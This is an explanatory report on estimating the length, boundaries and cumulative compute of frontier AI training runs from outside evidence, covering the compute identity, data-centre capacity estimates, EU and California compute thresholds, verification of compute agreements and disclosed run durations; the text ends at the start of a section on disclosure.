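# Inferring the duration and boundaries of a frontier training run from outside

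## Why the length of a training run matters and why outsiders rarely know it

A training run is a continuous effort to train one AI model on one or more clusters of machines, including any restarts after breakdowns. A run for one of the largest models can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the total computing used to train the model depends directly on how long the run lasts. Outsiders can often estimate how powerful the machines are, because large data centres are hot and hard to hide, but they rarely know how long the machines were used to train a particular model. Developers seldom publish a run's start or end date, and a building full of chips looks much the same from above whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inferring a run's duration from outside therefore means putting bounds on those dates using evidence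 such as power draw and release dates.

### Models, machines and stages

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. It consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts gradually until the model does well at its task.

The adjusting takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and AI chips are processors that do many of these operations at once. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, though Google and Amazon design their own chips. The chips are mounted in racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A cluster is a large number of chips connected by one fast network so that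 they can work on a single job. OpenAI probably used a cluster of 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for GPT-4.

A data centre is the buildings that house the chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the largest ones, counts neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre, usually if they are within about 10 kilometres of each other. In late 2026 the largest on its list was Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts and matches the peak speed of about 1.5 million H100s. One site can run several jobs at once, so the cluster that trained a model may be only part of a data centre.

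The first and usually longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. This produces the base model. Mid-training continues the same process on selected data, often newer or of higher quality. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. People disagree about which training stages belong to "the run", and including or excluding a stage can change the run's length considerably.

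### The compute identity

The usual measure of training is the number of arithmetic operations it took, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who knows the hardware and the time can calculate it:

C = N × F × U × T

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips working on the run.
- F is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the utilisation, the share of that peak which training achieves, between 0 and 1.
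- T is the time for which the chips ran, in seconds.

The European Commission (2025) gives developers the same formula, with slightly different symbols, in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission tells them to apply the formula to each period and add up the results. U and T must cover the same span of time, so if T is the calendar time from the first step to the last, U must be an average that includes the stoppages.

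Two of the factors, F and U, are fairly easy to estimate. F comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For an H100 it is 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format and about double that in the 8-bit format, so guessing the wrong format makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about two. For U, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the EU, gives a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs.

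There is a counterpart in electricity. The power P that a run draws is the number of chips times the rated power of each, times an allowance for the rest of the server and for cooling. The energy E is then

E = P × T

Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to account for the server and by 1.08 (the 2025 value) to account for the building, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts for each 700-watt H100.

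Suppose a developer trains on 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in the 16-bit format. The cluster performs about 8.5 × 10²³ operations a day and draws about 34 megawatts at full load. The table gives the results for three run lengths and compares them with 10²⁶ FLOP. California's frontier AI law covers models above that level, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

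| Length of run | Training compute | Multiple of 10²⁶ FLOP | Electricity at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.51 | 50 GWh |
| 120 days | 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.03 | 99 GWh |
| 180 days | 1.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.54 | 149 GWh |

Every row assumes the same machines. The run crosses California's threshold on day 117, so an observer who knows everything about the cluster, but only that the run lasted between two and six months, cannot tell whether the law covers the model.

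Because C is the product of N, F, U and T, an error in T produces the same proportional error in C. If T is 10% too high, C is 10% too high. A threefold uncertainty about time leaves a threefold uncertainty about compute, even if the other three numbers are exact.

There are ways round T. Dividing C by E cancels the time, and for the cluster above leaves about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Somebody who had the run's total energy could therefore get the compute without knowing the dates. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a site's energy into FLOP in roughly this way, though they warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The trouble is that what outsiders usually estimate is P, the capacity, and to get from capacity to energy they need T again. (They also need the load: Epoch AI puts average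 consumption at 60–80% of capacity.)

Another method estimates C without using hardware data. For most language models, C is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trained. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from this method and the hardware method usually agree within a factor of two. One could then use C to solve for the duration, T = C / (N × F × U). But parameter counts and dataset sizes are among the things developers guard most closely, so this method is mostly unusable for closed models.

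### How well outsiders know capacity

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates a data centre's power capacity and the number of chips inside. Its researchers find the cooling equipment in satellite images and count the units and the fans on each. They use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and so how much power the computing equipment inside (the "IT power") can draw. They check this estimate against permits and company documents. They then work out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time and divide the IT power by the power needed per chip.

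Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model starts from a count of fans. Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range slightly overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch tuned it partly on the same reference data, but the results are still very good for such an indirect method.

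"Within a factor of 1.4" means up to 1.4 times too high or too low, so the top of the range is about twice the bottom. For a duration of 60 to 180 days, the top is three times the bottom. Duration is therefore more uncertain even in this fairly moderate example, and no photograph supports either the 60 or the 180.

Epoch AI's confidence labels for training compute show how much missing facts widen the uncertainty of an estimate. When a developer reports the chip type, the number of chips, the time, the number format and the utilisation, Epoch AI labels the estimate "confident", meaning within a factor of three either way. It labels the GPT-4 estimate "speculative", meaning within a factor of 31, because only second-hand reports were available for the duration and hardware. That factor of 31 can't be divided neatly between time and chips, but guessing both evidently makes an estimate much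 less precise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* had to assume a duration when working out what a typical large cluster of 2023–24 could have produced. The commenter took 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and assumed four months of training. The result, 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is proportional to the assumed duration.

But capacity also has a serious weakness. The 1.4 applies to the power of a whole site, while N in the identity counts only the chips on the run. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much of it each user has. A run that uses half a site for 120 days does the same amount of computation as one that uses the whole site for 60, and the buildings look identical in both cases.

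Multiplying a site's capacity by a plausible duration gives only a ceiling on a training run's compute, and the true figure can be far lower. By Epoch AI's late-2026 figures, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 818,000 H100s at 8-bit speed. One model using the entire site for 120 days at 40% utilisation would take about 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Yet *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and adds that an Anthropic researcher, Sam McCandlish, confirmed that the figure includes post-training and RL. The full site would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days. The comparison is loose because the site was still growing when Anthropic trained those models, and Anthropic may have trained them elsewhere.

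### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, on how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which presents the results, describes the entire industry as systemically opaque about training compute.

Companies are more open about capacity. OpenAI has disclosed that it used a total of 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, with an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. These totals cover experiments and inference as well as training, and they don't include dates for any run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives figures on how the company divides its compute between uses. Those figures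 help outsiders estimate the share of chips used for training, but they would still need dates to work out the length of a run.

Information about individual models tends to emerge by accident or as a correction. After the writer Ethan Mollick published a piece on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the company told him that the model would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model; Willison (2025) reproduces his note. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, associates the leading models of 2026 with about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Neither figure necessarily contradicts Anthropic's, which covers most of its models and leaves room for a few much larger ones, but outsiders have no good way to tell which models those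 are.

### Three kinds of observer

How much anyone can find out depends on where they stand.

Public observers, such as Epoch AI or any journalist, have satellite images, permits, company statements, release dates and whatever else an outsider can find with patience.

A metered observer also has an instrument on the site's electricity supply that the operator cannot tamper with. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the use of a power meter on an input cable to look for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training. Its evidence comes from simulated power traces, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work at a real site. Installing such a meter would normally require the operator's consent or a legal order, though Wasil and colleagues point out that a state might obtain grid data by espionage.

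An inside observer might be an employee, an auditor or the cloud company that rents out the chips. Those with the training logs can read T directly, but not all inside observers have that much access. A cloud company that multiplies the number of chips a customer rented by the rental period gets only an upper bound on the customer's training run, as Erben and colleagues note. The public observer and the metered observer have to infer T from outside.

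### Who needs the answer

Forecasters need T to turn plans for data centres into predictions about models. Epoch AI expects the largest run two years on to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year from the roughly 100,000 used to train xAI's Grok 4. The number could be lower if runs get longer, as Epoch notes, because doubling the length of a run halves the number of chips needed for the same compute.

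Regulators need to know how long a training run lasted because several laws depend on cumulative compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP counts the original run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers calculate the total themselves, and the European Commission asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%, or 36 days on a 120-day run. A regulator checking the estimate from outside cannot get close to that accuracy. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's figure with one based on energy use, and would treat the two as implausibly far apart if they differed by more than a factor of ten. A developer could therefore report a third of its actual running time and still pass the test.

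Inferring a run's length is hardest for the parties to an agreement that limits or pauses training, because somebody may be trying to deceive them. Under a cap on compute, a developer who wants to cheat has reason to use a small cluster and train for longer. The 25,000 H100s in the example draw about 34 megawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it is less likely to notice sites below 100 megawatts. Yet in four months those chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which Anthropic says was enough for most of its recent models. backslashN concludes from Anthropic's figure that unmonitored clusters may soon be sufficient to train dangerous models, or may already be. Even if that is wrong, the figure means that the running time of modest clusters matters more than it did when everyone assumed the frontier required gigantic ones.

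Total compute matters little when verifying a pause. The other parties want to know whether a particular run stopped on the agreed day and did not resume, so they need dates and some agreement about what counts as stopping.

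## Where a run begins and ends: stages, restarts and chained runs

It is hard to agree on what counts as the start or end of a training run, because a frontier model usually goes through trial runs, breakdowns, restarts and several stages of training before its release. Two people reading the same logs could correctly report different durations, such as 100 days and 170 days.

### From trial runs to release

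A hypothetical developer has the cluster of 25,000 H100s from the earlier example. Its engineers begin with trial runs, training models a fraction of the planned size to choose settings and compare data mixtures. They apply what they learn to the final model but don't reuse any of the trial models' parameters.

The main run begins on day 1, when the software fills the large model with random parameters and makes the first adjustment, called a step. Something often breaks in a cluster of this size, and one fault can halt the whole job because the chips have to wait for each other. The software therefore saves checkpoints at regular intervals. After a fault, the engineers replace the machine and resume from the latest checkpoint, losing the repair time and any work the chips did since that save. Developers' published logs show that such stops are routine. In this example, they add six days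 to the run.

Suppose engineers notice on day 60 that the model has been getting worse since day 55. In a rollback, they return to the checkpoint from the end of day 55, skip the data that seem to have caused the trouble, and continue training. The chips worked normally for the five days after that checkpoint, but none of that training remains in the model.

If the engineers had given up on the model and started again from random parameters, it would be natural to move day 1 to the new start. A workable rule is that a restart from a checkpoint continues the run, while a restart from random parameters begins a new one. The rule is easy to apply with the logs but nearly useless without them, because an outsider sees the same machines stop and start in both cases.

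Pretraining ends on day 100. The cluster does other work for ten days while staff evaluate the base model. Mid-training runs from day 111 to day 125 and uses synthetic text (text written by another model), which took a separate group of 5,000 H100s 20 days to generate. After another short gap, RL runs from day 131 to day 170. A month of safety testing follows, and the developer releases the model on day 200. Training may continue after that, because developers can update a model after its release.

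### Four measures of one model

There are four useful ways to say how long, or how large, this run was:

- **Elapsed time** is the calendar time from the first training step to the last, across all stages.
- **Active time** is the part of the elapsed time in which the chips were training this model. It leaves out pauses and breakdowns but includes work that a rollback later discards.
- **Pretraining time** is the elapsed time of the pretraining stage alone.
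- **Cumulative compute** is the number of operations over all stages. It is an amount and not a duration, but it often does the job people want a duration for.

Suppose the chips reach 40% utilisation during pretraining and mid-training, but 20% during RL, when they spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which uses them less efficiently. Breakdowns take up one day of mid-training and two days of RL.

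| Stage | Calendar days | Days of computing | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1–100 | 94 | 8.03 |
| Mid-training | 111–125 | 14 | 1.20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 131–170 | 38 | 1.62 |
| All three | 1–170 | 146 | 10.85 |

The elapsed time is 170 days, the active time is 146 days and the pretraining time is 100 days. Cumulative compute is 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.12 × 10²⁶ FLOP including the synthetic text.

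An outsider who puts the wrong one of these durations into the compute identity gets the wrong answer even with perfect dates. Assuming the whole cluster runs at 40% utilisation, the elapsed time gives 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third too high. The pretraining time gives 8.5 × 10²⁵, about a fifth too low, and the 200 days from first step to release give 1.7 × 10²⁶, 57% too high. The pretraining figure is also below California's threshold of 10²⁶, which the model crosses about 18 days of computing into RL, a stage that many people would not think of as part of the run.

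Where the run's boundaries are drawn matters little for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the model passes it on its twelfth day of computing. The boundaries matter when a model's total compute is close to a threshold, or when someone needs the run's start and end dates.

### Chained runs

So far we have assumed that a run starts from random parameters and produces one released model. Developers often start from parameters they have already trained instead, and then the run has no single obvious beginning.

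The simplest case is several releases from one base model. Suppose a second team takes the hypothetical model as it stood after mid-training, with 9.23 × 10²⁵ FLOP behind it, and gives it a different course of RL that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A sensible count for each release includes the shared base and that release's own RL, so the second model's count is 1.12 × 10²⁶. Adding the counts for the two releases overstates the developer's total compute, because it includes the base twice. The sum is 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the actual total is 1.3 × 10²⁶. If the second team had started from the first finished model, that model's RL would belong in the second count too. An outsider can't tell from the release dates which starting point the second team used, though there are tests for whether two models share a base.

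A developer can also take an old base model and continue its pretraining. If the developer in this example returned to its base model a year later and trained it for another 60 days at full speed, it would add 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well under 10²⁶, but it brings the model's total to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The total is the sensible count because the old training is still present in the parameters. No single number describes the run's duration well. Elapsed time is well over a year from the first step, most of it idle, but only 60 days from when training resumed. It is better to report active time for the whole chain and elapsed time for each run in it.

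A less familiar method is to grow a larger model from a smaller one. Engineers copy a trained model's parameters into a bigger network, for example by repeating some of its layers, and train the result further. The compute count should include both phases, but an estimate based on parameters and tokens has to calculate each phase separately. For example, a model with 20 billion parameters might be trained on 5 trillion tokens, then grown to 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion more. At six operations per parameter per token, the phases use 6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 6.6 × 10²⁴ together. Applying the final size to all 15 trillion tokens gives 9 × 10²⁴, which is 36% too high.

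The hardest case is training on another model's outputs, often called distillation when a large "teacher" model is used to train a smaller "student". The student can start from random parameters, so its training counts as a new run under the rule of following the parameters, but much of its ability comes from the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on that text takes only 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The generation clearly belongs in the count, since the developer did it for this student, and it accounts for most of the total compute.

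People disagree about whether the teacher's own training belongs in the student's total. If that training took 10²⁶ FLOP, including it multiplies the total by about 20. One argument for including it is that the student could not have become so capable with so little compute without it. But one teacher can serve hundreds of students, and text from AI models is now all over the internet, so almost every new model would inherit a share of the training compute of almost every old one. It is probably better to leave the teacher's training out of the total and name the teacher beside it, so that readers don't take a small total as evidence of a weak model.

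### What the law counts

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of "the large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds its general capabilities. Any smaller experimental runs before it do not start the lifecycle. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including changes after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The hypothetical model's lifecycle therefore begins on day 1 and has no fixed end, and two releases from its base count as one model. The Commission chose this broad reading because distillation and model merging make it difficult to say where one model stops and the next begins.

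Its rule for compute is equally broad. Developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is much shorter. It counts compute from the original run, fine-tuning, RL and any "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
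|---|---|---|
| The original large run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and RL | Counts | Counts |
| Training behind inherited parameters | Counts | Counts where the developer modifies an earlier model |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data open to the public | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Left out | Not mentioned |
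| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Left out | Not mentioned |

In the Commission's example on synthetic data, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. The same reasoning seems to cover failed attempts during RL, although the Commission does not say so. Under the exception for public data, the total for the student model above is 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the developer keeps the teacher's text private and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the text is public, even though the training is the same.

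The Commission's guidance doesn't settle whether to count compute discarded in a rollback. The five discarded days in the hypothetical run used 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One could exclude them because they contributed nothing to the final model, or include them because the chips were updating its parameters and the Commission wants all such updates counted. They make up about 4% of the total, well within the 30% error that the Commission accepts, so the choice would matter only in a run that lost much more of its compute to rollbacks.

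The AI Act and the Commission's guidelines are in more serious tension over the end date. The Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as including work to improve a model "prior to deployment". But in its guidelines, the Commission tells developers whose initial estimate falls below the threshold to keep tracking compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which continues after release. Under that reading, a model could cross 10²⁵ FLOP years after deployment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

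When a different company modifies the model, the Commission normally treats that company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, a third is about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 44 days on the same cluster. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, perhaps because the original developer kept it secret, the threshold for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster reaches in four days.

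SB 53 has no such fraction. Read literally, it makes a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model start from the original run's total, however little compute the company adds, though a court might read the clause more narrowly. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass 10²⁶. A developer that planned the RL stage from the outset would qualify on day 1. One that planned to stop after mid-training, at 9.2 × 10²⁵, and changed its mind later would qualify only after the change. Satellite images cannot show what a developer intends. SB 53 also does not define "initiated", so it is unclear whether a trial run would be enough.

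New York has since adopted California's wording in an amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its governor signed on 27 March 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) by the law firm Cooley. Cooley points out that post-training can now push a model over the threshold even if pretraining did not, as happens with the hypothetical model. The amendment also removed a clause on distillation. That clause covered smaller models that a developer trained with a frontier model or its outputs to reach similar capabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It would have applied to the student model above if the teacher was a frontier model and the student's abilities came close. The law no longer covers the student, because its own compute is far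 below 10²⁶.

California's definitions may change too. The California Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both are harder when the compute count includes all later modifications, because nobody knows when training starts how much RL a model will eventually receive, and outsiders find post-training harder to identify than a long pretraining run.

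EU legislators amended the AI Act in May 2026. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the amendment dealt with missing technical standards and national governance, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Separately, the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

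### Counting compute without run boundaries

Because a run has so many possible starts and ends, one option is to ignore them and count only compute. The main advantage is that this removes an easy way to cheat. If a rule limits each run to 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer can stop at 9 × 10²⁵, save a checkpoint, and call what follows a new run. Counting all the compute used to train the parameters across the whole chain gives the same total however the developer divides the work.

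*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a compute limit without identifying any run. A data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips do. Inspectors verify parts of the register, perhaps by re-running some of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

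Over 180 days, the 25,000 H100s provide 108 million chip-hours, and reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million. To rule out training on that scale, the operator would have to show that at least 38 million chip-hours went to other uses, or more if it might achieve a higher utilisation. This calculation doesn't require knowing when a run started.

This method introduces another boundary, the accounting period. Suppose the operator leaves 60 million chip-hours unexplained in one half-year and 60 million in the next. Each amount is below 70 million, but a saved checkpoint could join them into one run of 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to carry unexplained hours forward between periods. They would also have to cover all the operator's sites, since Scher and Thiergart expect that a state evading an agreement might spread its training over many small clusters.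 Scher and Thiergart also doubt that a focus on pretraining will last, because future agreements may need to cover post-training and inference.

A cumulative count leaves out timing. A total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could come from six months of continuous work or three years of occasional training. The total also doesn't show when a new capability could first appear. That could happen at any checkpoint, and staff can use a checkpoint internally long before any public release. In the hypothetical run, RL supplies only 15% of the compute, raising the total from 9.2 to 10.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it might produce most of the improvement at programming or at breaking into computers.

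Systems trained with equal compute can also differ in ability, especially when one comes from a long chain of runs. OpenAI kept changing the design of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, while it was training. It then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version won 98% of its games against the old one, with about a fifth of the compute used over the old version's whole chain.

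Inspectors would need readings at two known dates to verify a pause with a cumulative count. An unchanged total would be good evidence that training had stopped, provided the count covered every cluster the developer could use.

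## How long disclosed runs have lasted

When a developer publishes no dates, the length of other runs provides a starting estimate. Known pretraining runs for language models trained with at least 10²⁴ FLOP have lasted between three weeks and six months, with the very largest models clustering around three months. Few figures are available, especially for the developers whose runs people most want to date.

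### Epoch AI's record

Epoch AI has the main collection of training times. Its 2025 analysis covers 38 language models released since 2020 that were among the five largest by compute when they came out and for which Epoch had an estimate of training time. A line fitted to the logarithm of training time against publication date shows growth of about 1.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Epoch expects the growth to stop when runs last around nine months, for economic reasons.

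An older Epoch analysis, by Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, covers notable AI models of every kind and goes back to 2010. Growth there is slower, at 1.2 times a year. The accompanying table of individual runs, which Epoch AI has extended to July 2025, is more useful than either trend. It contains six language models with at least 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute:

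| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
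| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

The median run lasted 93.5 days, and the longest took only 15 days more than the shortest. These runs show no sign of growth in training time, which seems to have come earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 15 days in 2020, and Google trained PaLM in 64 days in 2022. xAI trained Grok 3 with about 17 times GPT-4's compute in slightly less than GPT-4's 95 days, so it used far more computing power at once. If training time had kept growing by 1.4 times a year from GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, and a frontier model released in December 2026 would take about 330.

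Six models are too few to prove that growth has ended, and not all six durations come from the developers. GPT-4's, for instance, is based on second-hand reports. Still, the table is a good reason not to forecast by extending the 1.4 trend to 2026.

Training times vary much more among smaller models. The table has another six language models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and their runs lasted from 21 to 180 days. The shortest and longest runs used almost the same compute. ByteDance's MegaScale model took 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 21 days, while Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 180 days. Compute is therefore a poor guide to how long a run lasted unless one also knows the size of the cluster.

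### Working out a duration from other figures

Some developers publish chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that pretraining its V3 model took about 2.66 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Dividing the chip-hours by the number of chips gives about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

The division works only if the cluster stayed the same size. If DeepSeek had done half the work on 1,024 chips and half on 2,048, the same chip-hours would have taken 81 days. The result is elapsed time if the developer counted the hours that chips spent idle after a breakdown, and closer to active time if it didn't. The method also fails when several runs go on at once, as often happens in post-training, because it treats them as if they happened one after another.

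Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) allows a less direct estimate of a run's length. Microsoft pretrained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, on about 8,000 GB200 chips. The report gives 51 hours of overhead and a "goodput" of 90.0%, meaning that the run would have taken 90% as long without any trouble. If the 51 hours account for the other 10%, the run lasted 510 hours, or about 21 days.

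As a check, the compute identity gives about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Microsoft's pretraining run, which used 34.7 billion parameters per token and 30 trillion tokens. At the reported utilisation of 20%, 8,192 chips would take 424 hours. Including the 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training raises the figure to 474 hours. The goodput calculation implies 459 trouble-free hours, which falls between the two. Three weeks is therefore about right, but these figures don't show whether that includes mid-training.

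Without Microsoft's utilisation figure, an outsider doing this sum would probably have got it badly wrong. They would probably have got Beam's run length badly wrong too. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. The model uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Assuming the usual 30–50% utilisation, an outsider would have estimated six to nine days, less than half the run's real length.

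Reflection's utilisation averaged 18% while training was running, or about 13% over all 21.9 days, including stoppages. Beam and Microsoft's model are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token and have to move a lot of data between chips to do so. That probably explains some of the low utilisation. Two developers are a small sample, but 15–20% seems a better starting assumption than 40% for recent models of this type.

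Estimating a run's duration from tokens also requires the number of tokens, which developers may not disclose even when they release the model. NVIDIA's listing for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the size of its training data as undisclosed.

### Stoppages and lost work

Developers' logs show how much elapsed time exceeds active training time. The best-known log covers 54 days of pretraining for Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,384 H100s. Meta counted 466 interruptions, or more than eight a day, of which 419 were unplanned. By Meta's account, effective training time still exceeded 90% because recovery was mostly automatic and quick.

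Reflection AI's newer log shows a rougher run. Of the 21.9 days, the cluster spent 16.9 (77.0%) on steps that were kept in the final model and 1.7 on other work. It lost the remaining 3.3 days to failures and repeated work.

The job recovered from a stoppage 103 times, about five times a day. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes from failure to the next training step. At that length, 103 recoveries would add up to only 17 hours, so most of the 3.3 days must have come from lost progress and a minority of much longer outages. The 77% also doesn't account for slow training after restarts. The median time to get back to 90% of normal speed was 34 minutes, and on 19 occasions the job crashed again before it had fully recovered its speed.

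Reflection relaunched the job with its accumulated fixes for the last fifth of the training steps, and the productive share rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. At that rate, the whole run would have taken about 18 days. So the run's length could have varied by nearly four days with the same developer, model and chips, depending on how well the software handled faults.

Reflection's 77% and Microsoft's 90% measure different things, so they don't show that Microsoft's cluster was more reliable, though it may have been. Microsoft AI counts slow running as overhead, and that accounted for 18 of its 51 hours. Reflection counts only stoppages, other uses of the cluster and discarded work. Microsoft's chips ran no training steps for 14 hours, so its active time was about 97% of its elapsed time. Reflection's was between 77% and roughly 90%, since active time includes steps that the engineers later discarded.

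For an outside estimator, stoppages matter much less than not knowing whether a run took one month or six. Ignoring stoppages would overstate active time by around 3% in Microsoft's case and at most 30% in Reflection's.

### What a published duration leaves out

Most of the durations above cover pretraining only, which used to matter little because post-training was short. For example, DeepSeek reported about 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, which its 2,048 chips could have done in under three hours.

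More than half of Beam's training time, by contrast, came after pretraining. Reflection AI pretrained Beam for 21.9 days, then ran two stages of mid-training, which took 69 and 24.8 hours, or about four days together. RL followed for about four weeks on 10,500 chips, more than pretraining used. If all 10,500 worked throughout, RL took about 7.1 million chip-hours, against 3.2 million for pretraining.

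Another recent report suggests a shorter post-training stage. *K2-Horizon* (Institute of Foundation Models, 2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes six models and includes the training logs for all of them. Post-training the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, took 13.3 days. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, took 8.6 of those days, and RL took 4.7. Post-training a model with a hundredth of the parameters took 13.2 days, so model size evidently did not determine the length.

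The Institute of Foundation Models trained separate versions of the largest model for five kinds of task, but its timeline counts only the longest sequence of RL runs that had to follow one another. It also leaves out the gaps between stages, when staff prepared data, ran tests or waited for the shared cluster. The calendar time from the first step to the last was therefore longer than the sum of the stages, but the timeline doesn't show by how much.

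The pretraining time is probably a decent approximation of the whole run's length for the six large models in Epoch's table, which came out between 2023 and early 2025, but it may not be for a model from late 2026.

### Who discloses

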